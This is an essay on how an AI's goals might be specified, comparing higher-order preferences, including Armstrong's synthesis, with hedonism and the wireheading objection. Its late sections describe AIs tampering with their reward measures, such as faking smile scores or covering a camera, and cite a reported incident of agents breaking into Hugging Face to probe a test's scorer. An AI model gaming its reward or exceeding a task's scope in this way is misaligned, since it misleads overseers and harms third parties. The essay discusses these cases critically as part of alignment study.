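Neither idea defines what is valuable. David Lewis did so in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), starting from the proposal that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict can therefore desire a drug without valuing it, if he does not want to desire it. Lewis then defined a value as something that people would be disposed to value if they could imagine it as fully and vividly as possible. Frankfurt's doctor wants to desire the drug, but only to understand his patients, and nobody would say that he values it. Lewis's account of valuing is therefore plausible only for desires that a person wants to have for their own sake.

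### Long-term, informed and moral preferences

Several other kinds of preference sound like higher-order preferences because people often appeal to them when criticising what someone wants at the moment. Wanting to own a house in ten years is a long-term preference, but it is first-order because it is about a house, not another preference. A higher-order preference can concern the next five minutes, as when a nervous actor waiting in the wings wishes he wanted to go on stage. Long-term and higher-order preferences often occur together. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes self-control as putting long-term goals ahead of short-term pleasure. The higher-order preferences here are those the paper mentions next, about which of the two should prevail and how much should be given up for it.

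An informed preference is one a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. A diner with a nut allergy orders a cake without knowing it contains almonds. If she knew, she would order something else, but she needn't have any opinion about her own desire for cake. The reluctant smoker, by contrast, may know everything about cigarettes and still want one.

Moral preferences can also be first-order or higher-order. Someone who wants factory farming to end has a first-order moral preference, while a pianist who wishes she enjoyed practising scales has a higher-order preference with no moral content. Sometimes a person would like to lose a desire that sounds moral. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, whose aversion to it persists even though she now sees no reason to stay in her marriage. An AI that gave extra weight to anything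 she expressed in moral language would favour the aversion she was brought up with over her own judgement.

Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of how her life is going as a whole. Surveys often measure it on a scale from 0 to 10. A man might answer 9 and still wish he were less jealous of his brother. Another might answer 3 because he has lost his job, but not want to change any of his desires.

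These distinctions make higher-order preferences hard to observe. Suppose the woman with the phone sets a timer that closes the video app at midnight. She may want to be rid of her desire for videos, or she may just want to be awake for a meeting tomorrow. To find out, the assistant would probably have to ask her something like, "If you could wake up tomorrow with no desire to watch videos, would you choose that?" But Franklin and colleagues warn that people don't always report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can influence the answer.

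### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published an agenda for turning one person's preferences of every order into a single utility function. He chose a utility function because he expected it to stay stable if an AI modified itself, not because he thought people have one. He wanted the result to be adequate rather than elegant, since an elegant theory might be simple only because it leaves out things people care about.

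Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. People model small parts of the world in their heads, and within such a model they judge one situation better than another while holding everything else fixed. Wishing to be rich rather than poor is a partial preference, and so is not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each is weighted by how strongly the person feels it. The AI also has to work out what a thought refers to in the outside world, and Armstrong suggests looking for patterns in the brain that predict features of that world. Some concepts will stop making sense in an unfamiliar world. A preference for "natural" products, for example, may have to become a preference for qualities people associate with the word, such as being healthy, traditional or non-polluting.

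At any moment, a person is thinking about very few of the things she has preferences about, so the AI would have to ask her questions or predict how she would answer them. But questions can also create preferences that weren't there. Armstrong therefore limits the AI to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that stay close to the person's ordinary state of mind, such as "Would you have liked sushi if you had walked past that restaurant?" This rules out a two-hour presentation designed to persuade her to like sushi. He allows questions about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, but gives the answers less weight because her concepts may not fit such a world.

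The AI then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged in one alley might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. Other preferences are harder to extend. Someone may value pleasant conscious experience without knowing how to tell which physical systems have it, and a standard machine-learning method might not settle the question for her. If it couldn't, the AI would face the hedonist's problem of measuring experience, even though its theory of value is built from preferences.

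Once the preferences cover the same possibilities and use comparable scales, the AI adds them up. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the extended preferences and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, the value of a possible world x is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …

Armstrong expects this sum to produce compromises. In one of his examples, an altruist with violent urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

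Armstrong treats some preferences about the kind of person one is differently from others. Suppose a woman wants to be both a good mother and an honest colleague. If one life scores 9 and 1 on these and another scores 5 and 5, a sum with equal weights rates them the same. Armstrong suggests a smooth minimum, a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score, so it favours the balanced life. This prevents the AI from offsetting the collapse of one part of a person's identity by improving another.

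At the next stage, the AI considers preferences about preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. It combines them using the same method of weights and sums, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below. If a man has racist instincts and wishes he didn't, the wish reduces the weight of the instincts. Each meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it in an ordering. Armstrong stresses that the higher ones need not dominate. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard shouldn't override a strong love for a particular person.

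People can also have preferences about the synthesis itself. A philosopher may think that higher-order preferences deserve extra weight, or that simple preferences do. The AI combines these views by the standard method and uses the result to adjust how it combines everything else. Armstrong allows preferences about the method, such as "give simple preferences extra weight", but not preferences about the outcome, such as "the final utility function should be simple".

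In this scheme, experience matters to the extent that the person prefers it. Armstrong gives "being satisfied with life" as an example of a preference about oneself, alongside being an honourable friend. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly believes it would make him happy and respected, the AI counts his preferences for happiness and respect, and steers him away from her. Someone who cares about little except feeling good will have a utility function much like a hedonist's. The synthesis filters out factual mistakes but not bad character, so a cruel man's utility function will favour cruelty unless he has other preferences that counteract it.

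### How much a wish about a wish weighs

Suppose scrolling has a weight of 4 for the woman with the phone and sleep has a weight of 3. If she had no higher-order preference, the assistant would favour scrolling. If her wish to be rid of the habit halves the weight of scrolling to 2, the assistant favours sleep. If the wish is mild and cuts the weight by only a tenth, to 3.6, the assistant still favours scrolling. The cut has to be more than a quarter for the assistant to favour sleep.

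An assistant usually has more than two options, and the sum can then produce a compromise. Suppose she has 100 spare minutes to divide between videos and extra sleep, and the value of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so that later minutes add less than early ones. With a weight of 4 on videos and 3 on sleep, the best division is 64 minutes of videos and 36 of sleep. If her higher-order preference halves the weight on videos, the best amount of video time falls to about 31 minutes, but if it cuts the weight by a tenth, that amount falls only to about 59.

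Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a harder case for this method. If his craving has a weight of 20 and his desire to refrain has a weight of 6, halving the craving still leaves it stronger, at 10 against 6. His wish to be free of the craving would have to cut its weight by more than 70 percent for the desire to refrain to prevail. An intense wish might do that, but under this method a strong craving can still prevail despite a sincere wish to be rid of it. Whether a higher-order preference should count for more than its strength alone would justify is a separate question, which Armstrong leaves partly to the person's own views about the synthesis.

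Armstrong also needs a way to set the size of the cut. He hopes to derive it from the trade-offs that people make in their own mental models, and he admits that some of his choices are arbitrary. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, is more concerned with the quality of the higher-order preferences themselves. People often make claims about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so each extra layer of such reasoning makes the critic trust the AI less. The critic would also prefer fewer hand-designed parts and more reliance on large models and computing power.

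A commenter on the critique suggested a simpler procedure. The AI would generate every reasonable interpretation of what a person has said, find cases where the interpretations disagree, and ask about those. If the woman says she wants to want her phone less, the assistant could ask whether that includes calls to her mother. The critic doubted that people could reliably convey their values this way, even with prompting, because they give contradictory answers about unfamiliar situations and haven't thought about them long enough. This objection is strong for questions about the distant future of humanity, but much weaker for a question about phone calls, which the woman can answer easily and correct next week.

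### The people we wish we were

An earlier proposal uses higher-order preferences more boldly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

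Knowing more and thinking faster would turn actual preferences into informed ones. The clause about the people we wished we were adds a higher-order element, because it bases the extrapolation on what a person would want after changing in a way she herself prefers. For example, a man might resent a colleague's promotion and want her to fail, but wish he weren't so envious. The extrapolation would use what he would want if he had become less envious, and he might then be pleased for her.

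Yudkowsky applied the same idea to the method. He wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes as they would wish it to, much as Armstrong lets preferences about the synthesis change the synthesis. But Yudkowsky's proposal moves further from the actual person. Armstrong's AI reweights preferences that the person has now or would express in answer to a short question, while Yudkowsky's predicts the preferences of someone who may never exist. Armstrong discards such predictions unless the person already wants the AI to follow them because, he argues, people can come to endorse almost anything in an unusual enough situation.

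The clauses can also conflict. A young man may wish he were more ruthless, but learning what ruthless people's lives are like might make him drop the wish. If the AI first makes him more ruthless and then informs him, he may no longer mind what he learns. The outcome could therefore depend on which change comes first, and extrapolating him "as he would wish" leaves open which version of him decides.

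### Where the orders stop

People who have preferences about their preferences can have preferences about those too. The woman with the phone may think she is too hard on herself about her habits and want to mind them less. Suppose this third-order preference reduces the cut in scrolling's weight from a half to a quarter. An assistant that considered only her first- and second-order preferences would favor sleep, but scrolling now has a weight of 3, equal to sleep, and a slightly stronger third-order preference would put it ahead.

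Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to the series of higher-order desires, but he thought a person could end it without being arbitrary. Someone who wants, without reservation or inner conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has made a decisive commitment. If asked whether he also wants to want that, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise.

Watson replied that second-order volitions are just more desires, so they add contenders to a conflict, and a person could be as indifferent to which of them prevails as the wanton is to which of his cravings does. If a decisive commitment is merely a refusal to consider desires of a still higher order, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, then the commitment settles the conflict without any need for higher-order desires, and a person could just as well commit herself directly to a course of action. Watson thought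 this is what people usually do. They first ask what is worth doing, and the answer gives them a reason to want the corresponding desire to prevail.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) follows Frankfurt's later attempts to stop the regress of higher-order desires. In 1988 Frankfurt compared the person to someone checking a sum, who could always check it again but can stop without being arbitrary once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. In 1992 he argued that it is enough for her to be satisfied with her desires, meaning that she has no tendency to change her condition. Peeters accepts that both answers stop the regress but thinks that neither explains what it is to be a person. He argues that constantly deciding which desires to accept or reject can turn into obsessive self-control. He draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who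 compared it to the illness of one of Freud's patients, a man who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thought the patient fell ill through trying to disown the hatred.

Being satisfied seems too weak a condition for freedom. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) objects that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied, since satisfaction that merely happens to someone doesn't make her free. This matters for any AI that can influence what people want, because the AI might itself produce the satisfaction.

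The regress is less serious for someone building an AI than it was for Frankfurt, who needed the higher desire to be more truly the person's own. Armstrong's synthesis needs only a list of the preferences a person has around a given time. Because a person's mind is finite, the list has a highest order, and the AI starts there and works down. Watson's complaint still applies to one step, because Armstrong lets a higher-order preference change the weight of a lower one instead of just adding the higher one to the sum. The idea of orders doesn't require this design choice, and a person's own views about the synthesis can support or oppose it.

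Watson's alternative also suggests that the assistant could ask the woman what she thinks is worth doing with her evenings, rather than which desires she would like to have. She may find that question easier to answer. The two questions will often lead to the same advice, but someone can think reading is worthwhile without wishing they longed to read.

Preferences that refer to themselves cause a further problem. If a man says, "Ignore all my preferences about my preferences," an AI that obeys must ignore that instruction too, and then it has no reason to ignore the others. Armstrong's ordering prevents such loops by letting each preference refer only to those below it, but he accepts that this leaves some real preferences unhandled. The one that worries him most is the common, non-paradoxical tendency to reject values because someone else imposed them. If an AI tells people what they really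 want, many will reject its list, even if they would have agreed with every item had they written it themselves. Armstrong thinks involving the person in constructing the values might help.

### Why behaviour is not enough

A theorem by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) strengthens Gabriel's objection to learning preferences from behaviour. As Franklin and colleagues summarise it, we cannot learn both how rational an agent is and what it prefers by observing it, unless we make normative assumptions.

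The argument treats behaviour as the product of two unknowns. Let π be a complete description of what a person would do in every situation, let R be a reward function that represents what she wants, and let p be a planner, meaning whatever process turns wants into actions, with all its flaws. An explanation of her behaviour is any pair for which

p(R) = π.

Several pairs of R and p fit the behaviour of the woman who scrolls past midnight equally well. Most people would offer one in which R rewards both sleep and entertainment and p gives her weak self-control late at night. But R could instead give 1 point to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, with a perfectly rational p, in which case she never makes a mistake. If the sign of that R is reversed and p always chooses the worst option, she behaves the same way but fails at everything she attempts. R could also be zero everywhere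 and p a fixed list of habits, in which case she wants nothing. More observation can't show which pair is right, because π already includes what she would do in every possible experiment.

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, but the theorem shows that this doesn't solve the problem either. The complexity of an explanation here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces the sensible pair can also generate her behaviour by running p on R. A few more lines, the same for every person, turn that behaviour into the pair in which she is perfectly rational. The absurd explanation is therefore at most a small fixed amount longer than the sensible one. It may well be shorter, since the sensible one has to separate her wants from her errors.

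Higher-order preferences seem to make the problem worse, because behaviour shows them even less clearly. Asking a person about them doesn't formally escape the theorem, because her answers are also behaviour, and a planner that always lies would fit the same answers. Armstrong responds by stating the missing assumption openly. He defines preferences as certain judgements inside a person's mental models, which are facts about how her brain works and not only about what she does. He acknowledges that this definition is a choice and that nothing in nature requires it. Under this definition, a person's statements are good evidence of her preferences when she is likely to be honest about what is going on in her head.

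The theorem therefore shows that somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of higher-order preferences before an AI starts learning them, not that an AI can't learn them. Rival approaches also require a decision about evidence. Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose more or less rationally, and a hedonist who relies on reports of pleasure assumes that the reports accurately reflect the feeling. Armstrong's assumption has the advantage that people make something like it whenever they try to understand one another, but a designer could still get the details wrong.

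### Idealised preferences already contain higher-order ones

A designer who finds this too complicated might instead use idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if she were rational, fully informed and free from pressure, and had plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues argue that this doesn't avoid higher-order preferences, because each requirement is a meta-preference about how to form preferences. Not everybody has these meta-preferences. Some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional and lively parts of their lives, and would distrust what they concluded after a month of quiet reflection.

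Deciding which conditions are ideal is difficult for higher-order theories as well as for their rivals. If higher-order preferences determine the ideal conditions, the AI can't use those conditions to check whether the preferences are good. For example, someone taught to distrust all her feelings would choose conditions that confirm the distrust.

Franklin and colleagues probably overstate the point where information is concerned. The diner with the nut allergy wants a cake that won't make her ill, so telling her about the almonds serves a desire she already has. We don't need to ask whether she also prefers to form her preferences in an informed way. Their argument is stronger for the other conditions. Her desire for cake doesn't determine whether to trust the decision she makes when calm over the one she makes when excited, or how long she should think before deciding.

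They add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one, a view also held by Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. That limits the damage a careless or badly taught higher-order preference can do, but not if the preference is both misguided and strong. It also means that calm reflection gets no automatic priority. If the assistant follows only what the woman with the phone wants at breakfast, when she is rested and has time to think, it has assumed that she would rather have her breakfast preferences than her midnight ones. She may well agree, but the assistant would have to ask her.

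## The wireheading objection

An assistant that served only the woman's experienced utility would estimate how each option would feel to her and pick the best, so it wouldn't have to choose between her breakfast preferences and her midnight ones. But for a very capable AI, the best option might be wireheading rather than videos or sleep. Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the activities that normally bring it.

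Critics of hedonism often treat this possibility as a refutation. Their argument has four premises:

1. The specification counts only experienced utility.
2. For the same resources, acting directly on brains produces more experienced utility than anything else does.
3. A capable optimiser takes whichever option scores highest.
4. The resulting world would be bad.

If all four are true, the specification is wrong, because it ranks a bad world first.

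The first premise holds for the total that Kahneman and colleagues defined, because an implant and a wedding that produced the same instant utility at each moment would have the same value. A designer can avoid the objection by also counting something else, but then her specification no longer relies on a single quantity.

An example with invented numbers shows how the next two premises work together. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources and serves a hundred people, each with an average instant utility of 3. Better housing, medicine and company would raise a person's average to 5 but take 100 units per person, so the AI could help ten people, for a total gain of 20. If an implant would raise the average to 9 and use only 10 units, the AI could give one to everybody, for a total gain of 600. An optimiser that compares totals would choose the implants even if their total gain were only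 21.

### What the electrodes did

The idea that an implant could do this goes back to an accident in the early 1950s, when James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was studying whether rats would seek or avoid electrical stimulation of a region in the midbrain. In one rat the electrode missed its target. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account. Whenever the rat went to a certain corner of its box, Olds gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back. By rewarding each step with another shock, he could lead it to a different corner within five minutes. He then kept food from the rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. He stimulated its brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, never reaching the food.

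*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) made the finding famous. To measure the strength of the effect, Olds let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. The first rat pressed it about once every five seconds. When he turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Later rats with electrodes in parts of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, pressed 2,000 times an hour.

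The stimulation clearly motivated the rats, because they also learned mazes to get it, much as hungry rats learn mazes to get food. This answered some critics who suspected that the current simply forced the animals to move. Olds wrote that the lever turned the strength of an animal's "desire" into a rate he could count. In the terms used for people, he had measured decision utility, but nothing in the apparatus measured how the stimulation felt.

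Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* recounts how the psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in the brains of institutionalised people in the 1950s. They had severe conditions such as schizophrenia and depression. One patient, known as B-19, was a young man with depression and suicidal thoughts who abused drugs. Heath also hoped to change his sexual orientation, which doctors now recognise as an unethical aim. B-19 avidly pressed a button that delivered current through his electrodes, and Heath reported that it gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

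Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) reexamined the case in *Pleasure systems in the brain* and doubted that B-19 felt much pleasure. Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt good, and described no behaviour suggesting that it did. The stimulation made B-19 want more sex and more stimulation, but never served as a substitute for sex.

More recent cases have been easier to interpret. In one study, doctors treated depression by stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on, and the researchers reported no effect on liking. But one patient, who had noticed no change in himself, remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went to see it the day after his operation. Another said she wanted to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed twelve years earlier.

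### Wanting without liking

Since the late 1980s the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting a reward and liking it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he says the idea surprised him because he had assumed the two always went together. He had also believed the leading theory of the time, that the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure.

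To test that theory, he needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal would work, so he used facial expressions. Newborn babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter, and rats react in similar ways. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, leaving about 1 percent of the normal level in the affected systems. The rats no longer wanted to eat, but when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever.

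Stimulating the hypothalamus with electrodes had the opposite effect. Rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but their faces showed no extra liking for the taste of sugar. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads more, as rats do when something tastes bitter.

Later studies found a similar split in people. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want cocaine or food, but not how much they say they like it. Some newer medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and 15 percent or more of patients who take them develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping. These patients don't typically report intense pleasure from what they pursue, and many find the urges disturbing.

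Compulsive self-stimulation is therefore poor evidence of pleasure. A rat that presses a lever 2,000 times an hour might be enjoying itself, or it might feel something more like an itch that scratching never relieves. Berridge and Kringelbach don't rule out that some electrodes have caused real pleasure. They also accept that stimulation can relieve pain and distress, and Kringelbach has seen it dramatically relieve patients' chronic pain. A hedonist would count that as a large benefit, but a limited one, because more current can't provide further relief once the pain is gone.

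An AI that gave everyone a lever like the one Olds built would probably fail by the hedonist's standard. It would do better under a specification based on choices, because people would choose the lever over everything else. This crude form of wireheading is therefore a stronger objection to decision utility than to experienced utility.

### An optimiser that finds the right circuits

The same researchers have begun to locate the brain circuits that produce liking, so the hedonist's relief may be brief. Berridge and his colleagues found small areas in rats' brains that they call hedonic hotspots. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes pleasure as a gloss that the brain adds to a sensation, as when these areas make a sweet taste pleasant.

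The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens takes up about a cubic millimetre, a tenth of the structure. When the researchers injected the hotspot with drugs that act like the brain's own opioids, rats licked their lips at least twice as often in response to sugar. The same drugs injected further back in the accumbens cut the reaction to about half of normal. Dopamine injected into the hotspot made the rats want food more without making them like it more. A second hotspot lies in a neighbouring region, and blocking opioid activity in either one prevents the other from increasing liking.

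These experiments are a long way from a technology for permanent bliss. The injections made a pleasant taste more pleasant, which doesn't show that they could create pleasure from nothing. Rats came to prefer the places where they had received the injections, but that preference could reflect wanting as well as liking. The human hotspots are also partly inferred. If they scale with brain size, each would measure about a cubic centimetre.

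But these obstacles are practical, and the argument concerns an AI that is very good at overcoming such obstacles. In a footnote to *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), Jeff Kaufman accepts that early experiments may have stimulated desire, but expects that people could learn what they were stimulating and aim for pleasure, or for both. A commenter on a related essay suggested that a proper machine would stimulate liking, wanting and learning together, so that its user would not feel that anything was missing.

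The distinction between wanting and liking also helps an AI that maximises experienced wellbeing. An AI that confused the two might waste resources stimulating the dopamine system, which drives wanting, instead of the brain's hedonic hotspots, which amplify liking.

Direct stimulation might not produce more good feeling than every alternative. The best feelings may require variety, surprise or other people, in which case constant stimulation would not produce them. The AI might then give people simulated lives full of varied pleasures, which raises the separate objection of the experience machine. But the hedonist can't assume that friendship and music are the most efficient ways to produce good feelings. Our pleasures evolved because they led our ancestors to eat, mate and cooperate, and we have no reason to expect that this made them efficient to produce.

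### Can the AI ask first?

A designer might accept all this and forbid the AI to alter anyone's brain without permission. This rule would be a side constraint, a limit on what an agent may do even when breaking it would better serve the agent's goal. The AI would still maximise experienced utility, but only through permitted actions.

The specification needs an explicit rule because people's objections count for very little in the sum. Suppose the AI operates on a man against his will. He spends ten days at an instant utility of −8, then forty years at 9. Without the operation he would have stayed at 3. Counting one point per day for each step on the scale, the ten days lower his total by 110 points and the forty years raise it by about 87,600, so his terror offsets only about 0.13 percent of the benefit.

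Kaufman describes a society where most people save up for wireheading and have it done at thirty, while a few refuse. If only happiness matters, he reasons, a government programme to operate on the holdouts could be right, perhaps even obligatory. The distress of people who hear about the programme would count against it, but might be small compared with decades of bliss. Kaufman finds this conclusion repellent, and it makes him wonder whether preferences matter in themselves.

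Whether a consent rule abandons the single-quantity specification depends on why the designer adds it. A hedonist may add it as a safeguard because she worries that the AI will misjudge what people feel, or that somebody will misuse a machine that can operate on unwilling people. She values the rule only because she expects it to lead to more happiness, given that machines make mistakes.

One way to tell is to ask whether she would keep the rule if she were certain that the AI was right about everybody's feelings and that nobody could misuse it. If she would remove it, she still believes that only experience matters. If she would keep it, she thinks that a person's refusal matters apart from how it feels to be overruled. Her AI may still have only one quantity to maximise, but her account of what is good for people then includes their preferences as well as their experience.

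A consent rule also doesn't protect future people, who can't refuse anything. The AI could obey the rule and still arrange for the next generation to be born with altered brains. Kaufman raises a related problem with the example of a society where pregnant women drink heavily. They tell a visitor that the baby doesn't care, which is true of a fetus too young to have preferences but doesn't make the drinking harmless. The rule also has to specify what counts as permission, because a capable AI could choose the moment and wording most likely to get a yes.

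Instead of adding a rule, the designer could limit the AI's capability, in line with the model by Marklund and colleagues, so that it never reaches the option of brain surgery. But her specification would still rank that option highest, and she would be relying on the AI never to find it.

### Would it be so bad?

A committed hedonist can reply that nothing is wrong with the ranking. If people felt wonderful for the rest of their lives and no one else suffered for it, she might ask what would be bad about that.

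*Wireheading Done Right* makes a detailed case for this view. It starts from the observation that good and bad events have surprisingly little lasting effect on most people's happiness, because mood tends to drift back to a personal set point. Some people are born with a high one. If that is unfair, changing the set point could do more good than changing people's circumstances.

The essay criticizes existing methods. Stimulants and opioids lose their effect with use, and stopping them brings on the opposite feeling. The essay claims that electrodes avoid these problems but tempt people to neglect food, sleep and their children. The claim that electrical bliss doesn't fade needs caution, since a rat that never stops pressing the lever shows only that it still wants the stimulation, not that it still enjoys it. Even a stimulant without side effects could narrow a person's interests to the present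 moment, so that she stopped saving for old age. The author wants to combine psychological, chemical, electrical and genetic methods so that people could be happy all the time without coming to regret it.

Such people might work, raise children and have long conversations, all while feeling very good, quite unlike a rat at a lever. Someone who is horrified by the rat's life may not object to theirs, which suggests that part of the horror is about helplessness and neglect.

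Hedonists also try to explain whatever aversion remains. *Wireheading Done Right* suggests that people reject hedonism partly because doing so makes them look sophisticated. This explanation is weak, since a view held for the sake of appearances can still be correct. Kaufman offers a better one, that we may look down on the pleasure of drugs only because drugs usually damage people's lives, and then carry the attitude over to a technology that wouldn't. If so, the aversion is little evidence against wireheading that does no such damage.

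Yudkowsky describes an aversion that this doesn't explain. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that he would never take one. Stock answered that the pills would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky granted that the pills would work and might be more fun, and said that he would therefore make sure never to take them. He wanted somebody to make a real discovery and enjoy it, and he thought that the full value required both.

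He also points out that a hedonist who reduces all value to happiness has to show that happiness is the only result that matters for its own sake. Happiness may follow from most of what we do, and may even be the most important result, but other things could still matter too.

A hedonist can use the neuroscience to answer this objection. Pressing a lever and refusing a pill are both evidence about wanting, so if a rat's frantic pressing doesn't prove that the current is good for it, a man's refusal doesn't prove that the pill would be bad for him. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, cites the separation of wanting from liking as evidence that people desire more than pleasure, and concludes that an AI shouldn't just maximise pleasure. The evidence does support his claim about desire. In one of the experiments he cites, rats that badly lacked salt wanted an intensely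 salty solution before they had ever found it pleasant. But the hedonist claims that only pleasure is good for people, and she can accept that they often want other things.

Her reply blocks the direct inference from "people would refuse" to "it would be bad". But it doesn't give anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view a reason to abandon it, because he had considered the pill at its best and judged that something would be missing, rather than arguing from a mere urge. Hedonism also rests on considered judgements, such as that agony is bad whatever its cause, and it is hard to see why those should count if his doesn't.

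The wireheading argument doesn't refute hedonism for someone willing to accept the outcome, but it does show how much a designer would risk by assuming hedonism is true. If she built the machine and discovery and friendship turned out to matter in themselves, she would have removed them from the world, and nobody left in it would want to bring them back.

### When the AI raises the reading instead

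All of this assumes that the AI really makes people feel good. In practice it would have to estimate their feelings from something it can observe, such as faces, voices or answers to questions. It could then engage in measure tampering, which means raising the reading that stands for its goal without achieving the goal. Some authors call this wireheading too, but unlike a wireheaded person, who feels wonderful, a person whose happiness score has been faked may feel nothing at all. Hedonists would also consider that a disaster.

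The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early proposal that faced this problem. In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), he suggested first training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into much more intelligent ones, as the source of their rewards. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and act on the predictions. Hibbard hoped this would amount to something like love for all humans.

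Yudkowsky replied in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a superintelligence that had learned its goal from pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. It would have learned to tell smiles from frowns, but not to tell a happy person from a microscopic drawing of one, because nobody had thought to include such drawings in the training pictures.

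Hibbard objected that this assumed an absurdly bad version of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that no human would mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person.

Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence could tell the difference. But its reward would come from the recogniser, which would have been tested on the kinds of faces people have. Suppose the recogniser scores a laughing child at 0.97 and a pattern no one has ever seen at 0.99. That error would never show up in ordinary use. An AI that searches every possible arrangement of matter for the highest score would find the pattern, and could know that it isn't a child. A better recogniser has fewer such errors, so his answer reduces the danger, but high accuracy on ordinary faces can't establish that none are left.

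Hibbard later changed his approach. In *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012), he proposed that an AI should infer a model of the world from its observations, and then calculate utility from the model instead of from the observations themselves. Under the older design, an AI that gets its reward from a camera pointed at a crowd could score well by taping a photograph of smiling people over the lens. With the newer design, its model would include the tape, the photograph and the unhappy crowd behind it, so taping over the lens would not increase its utility.

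This deals with tampering at the sensor, but the designer still has to say which part of the model counts as happiness. If she picks smiles, the AI could stimulate the muscles of real faces, and its model would correctly record a crowd of smiling people. If she manages to pick out good feeling itself, the AI has to produce real good feeling, but it could do that by wireheading everyone, which was the original objection.

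Berridge's research shows how hard it would be to pick out the feeling. The basic circuits for facial reactions to taste lie in the brainstem, though higher regions control them, and he thinks these reactions can occur without any conscious pleasure. Self-reports have weaknesses too. In one study Berridge describes, researchers showed thirsty people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The participants' ratings of their own mood didn't change, but those who had seen happy faces poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more and would have paid more for it. Two people can also rate the same pain differently because one of them has been through childbirth. An AI that checked faces against reports would be harder to fool than one that used either alone, but an AI that was trying to raise both could look for errors to exploit in each.

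Current systems already go after their scores in ways that nobody intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. An AI rewarded for smiles would have the same kind of reason to investigate the camera, although learning how a scorer works isn't the same as changing the score, and the test had nothing to do with anyone's happiness.

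### Why higher-order preferences seem to escape

A specification built from higher-order preferences appears to avoid wireheading easily, because most people don't want to be wireheaded. Muehlhauser asks people to imagine that scientists could connect them to a machine that gives them the greatest possible pleasure for a very long life, and then launch them into deep space where no one could interfere. He says most decline, though he offers no survey.

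The wish to decline the machine is by itself a first-order preference about what happens to one's body and brain. Many people would also object to what they would become. A mother might be horrified to think she would no longer want to see her children, even if she knew she wouldn't miss them. That is a preference about her own desires, and an AI that used Armstrong's synthesis would count it against the operation. The same approach deals with Olds's lever. A patient who presses his button all day clearly wants the current, but the AI would also consider whether he wants to want it.

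The AI wouldn't need a separate rule about consent either, since people's objections would already be among the preferences it was trying to satisfy. And if someone had thought carefully about wireheading and both wanted the bliss and wanted to want it, the AI would have reason to help her. That seems more reasonable than forcing wireheading on everyone or forbidding it to everyone.

One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay thought that what people say they would do is almost worthless as evidence. He pointed to how strongly the online game World of Warcraft holds its players, and predicted that if a wireheading machine were easy to get, the streets would be deserted. He may be right that many people would use it, but they might still wish they hadn't wanted it, and a specification based on higher-order preferences is supposed to take that wish into account.

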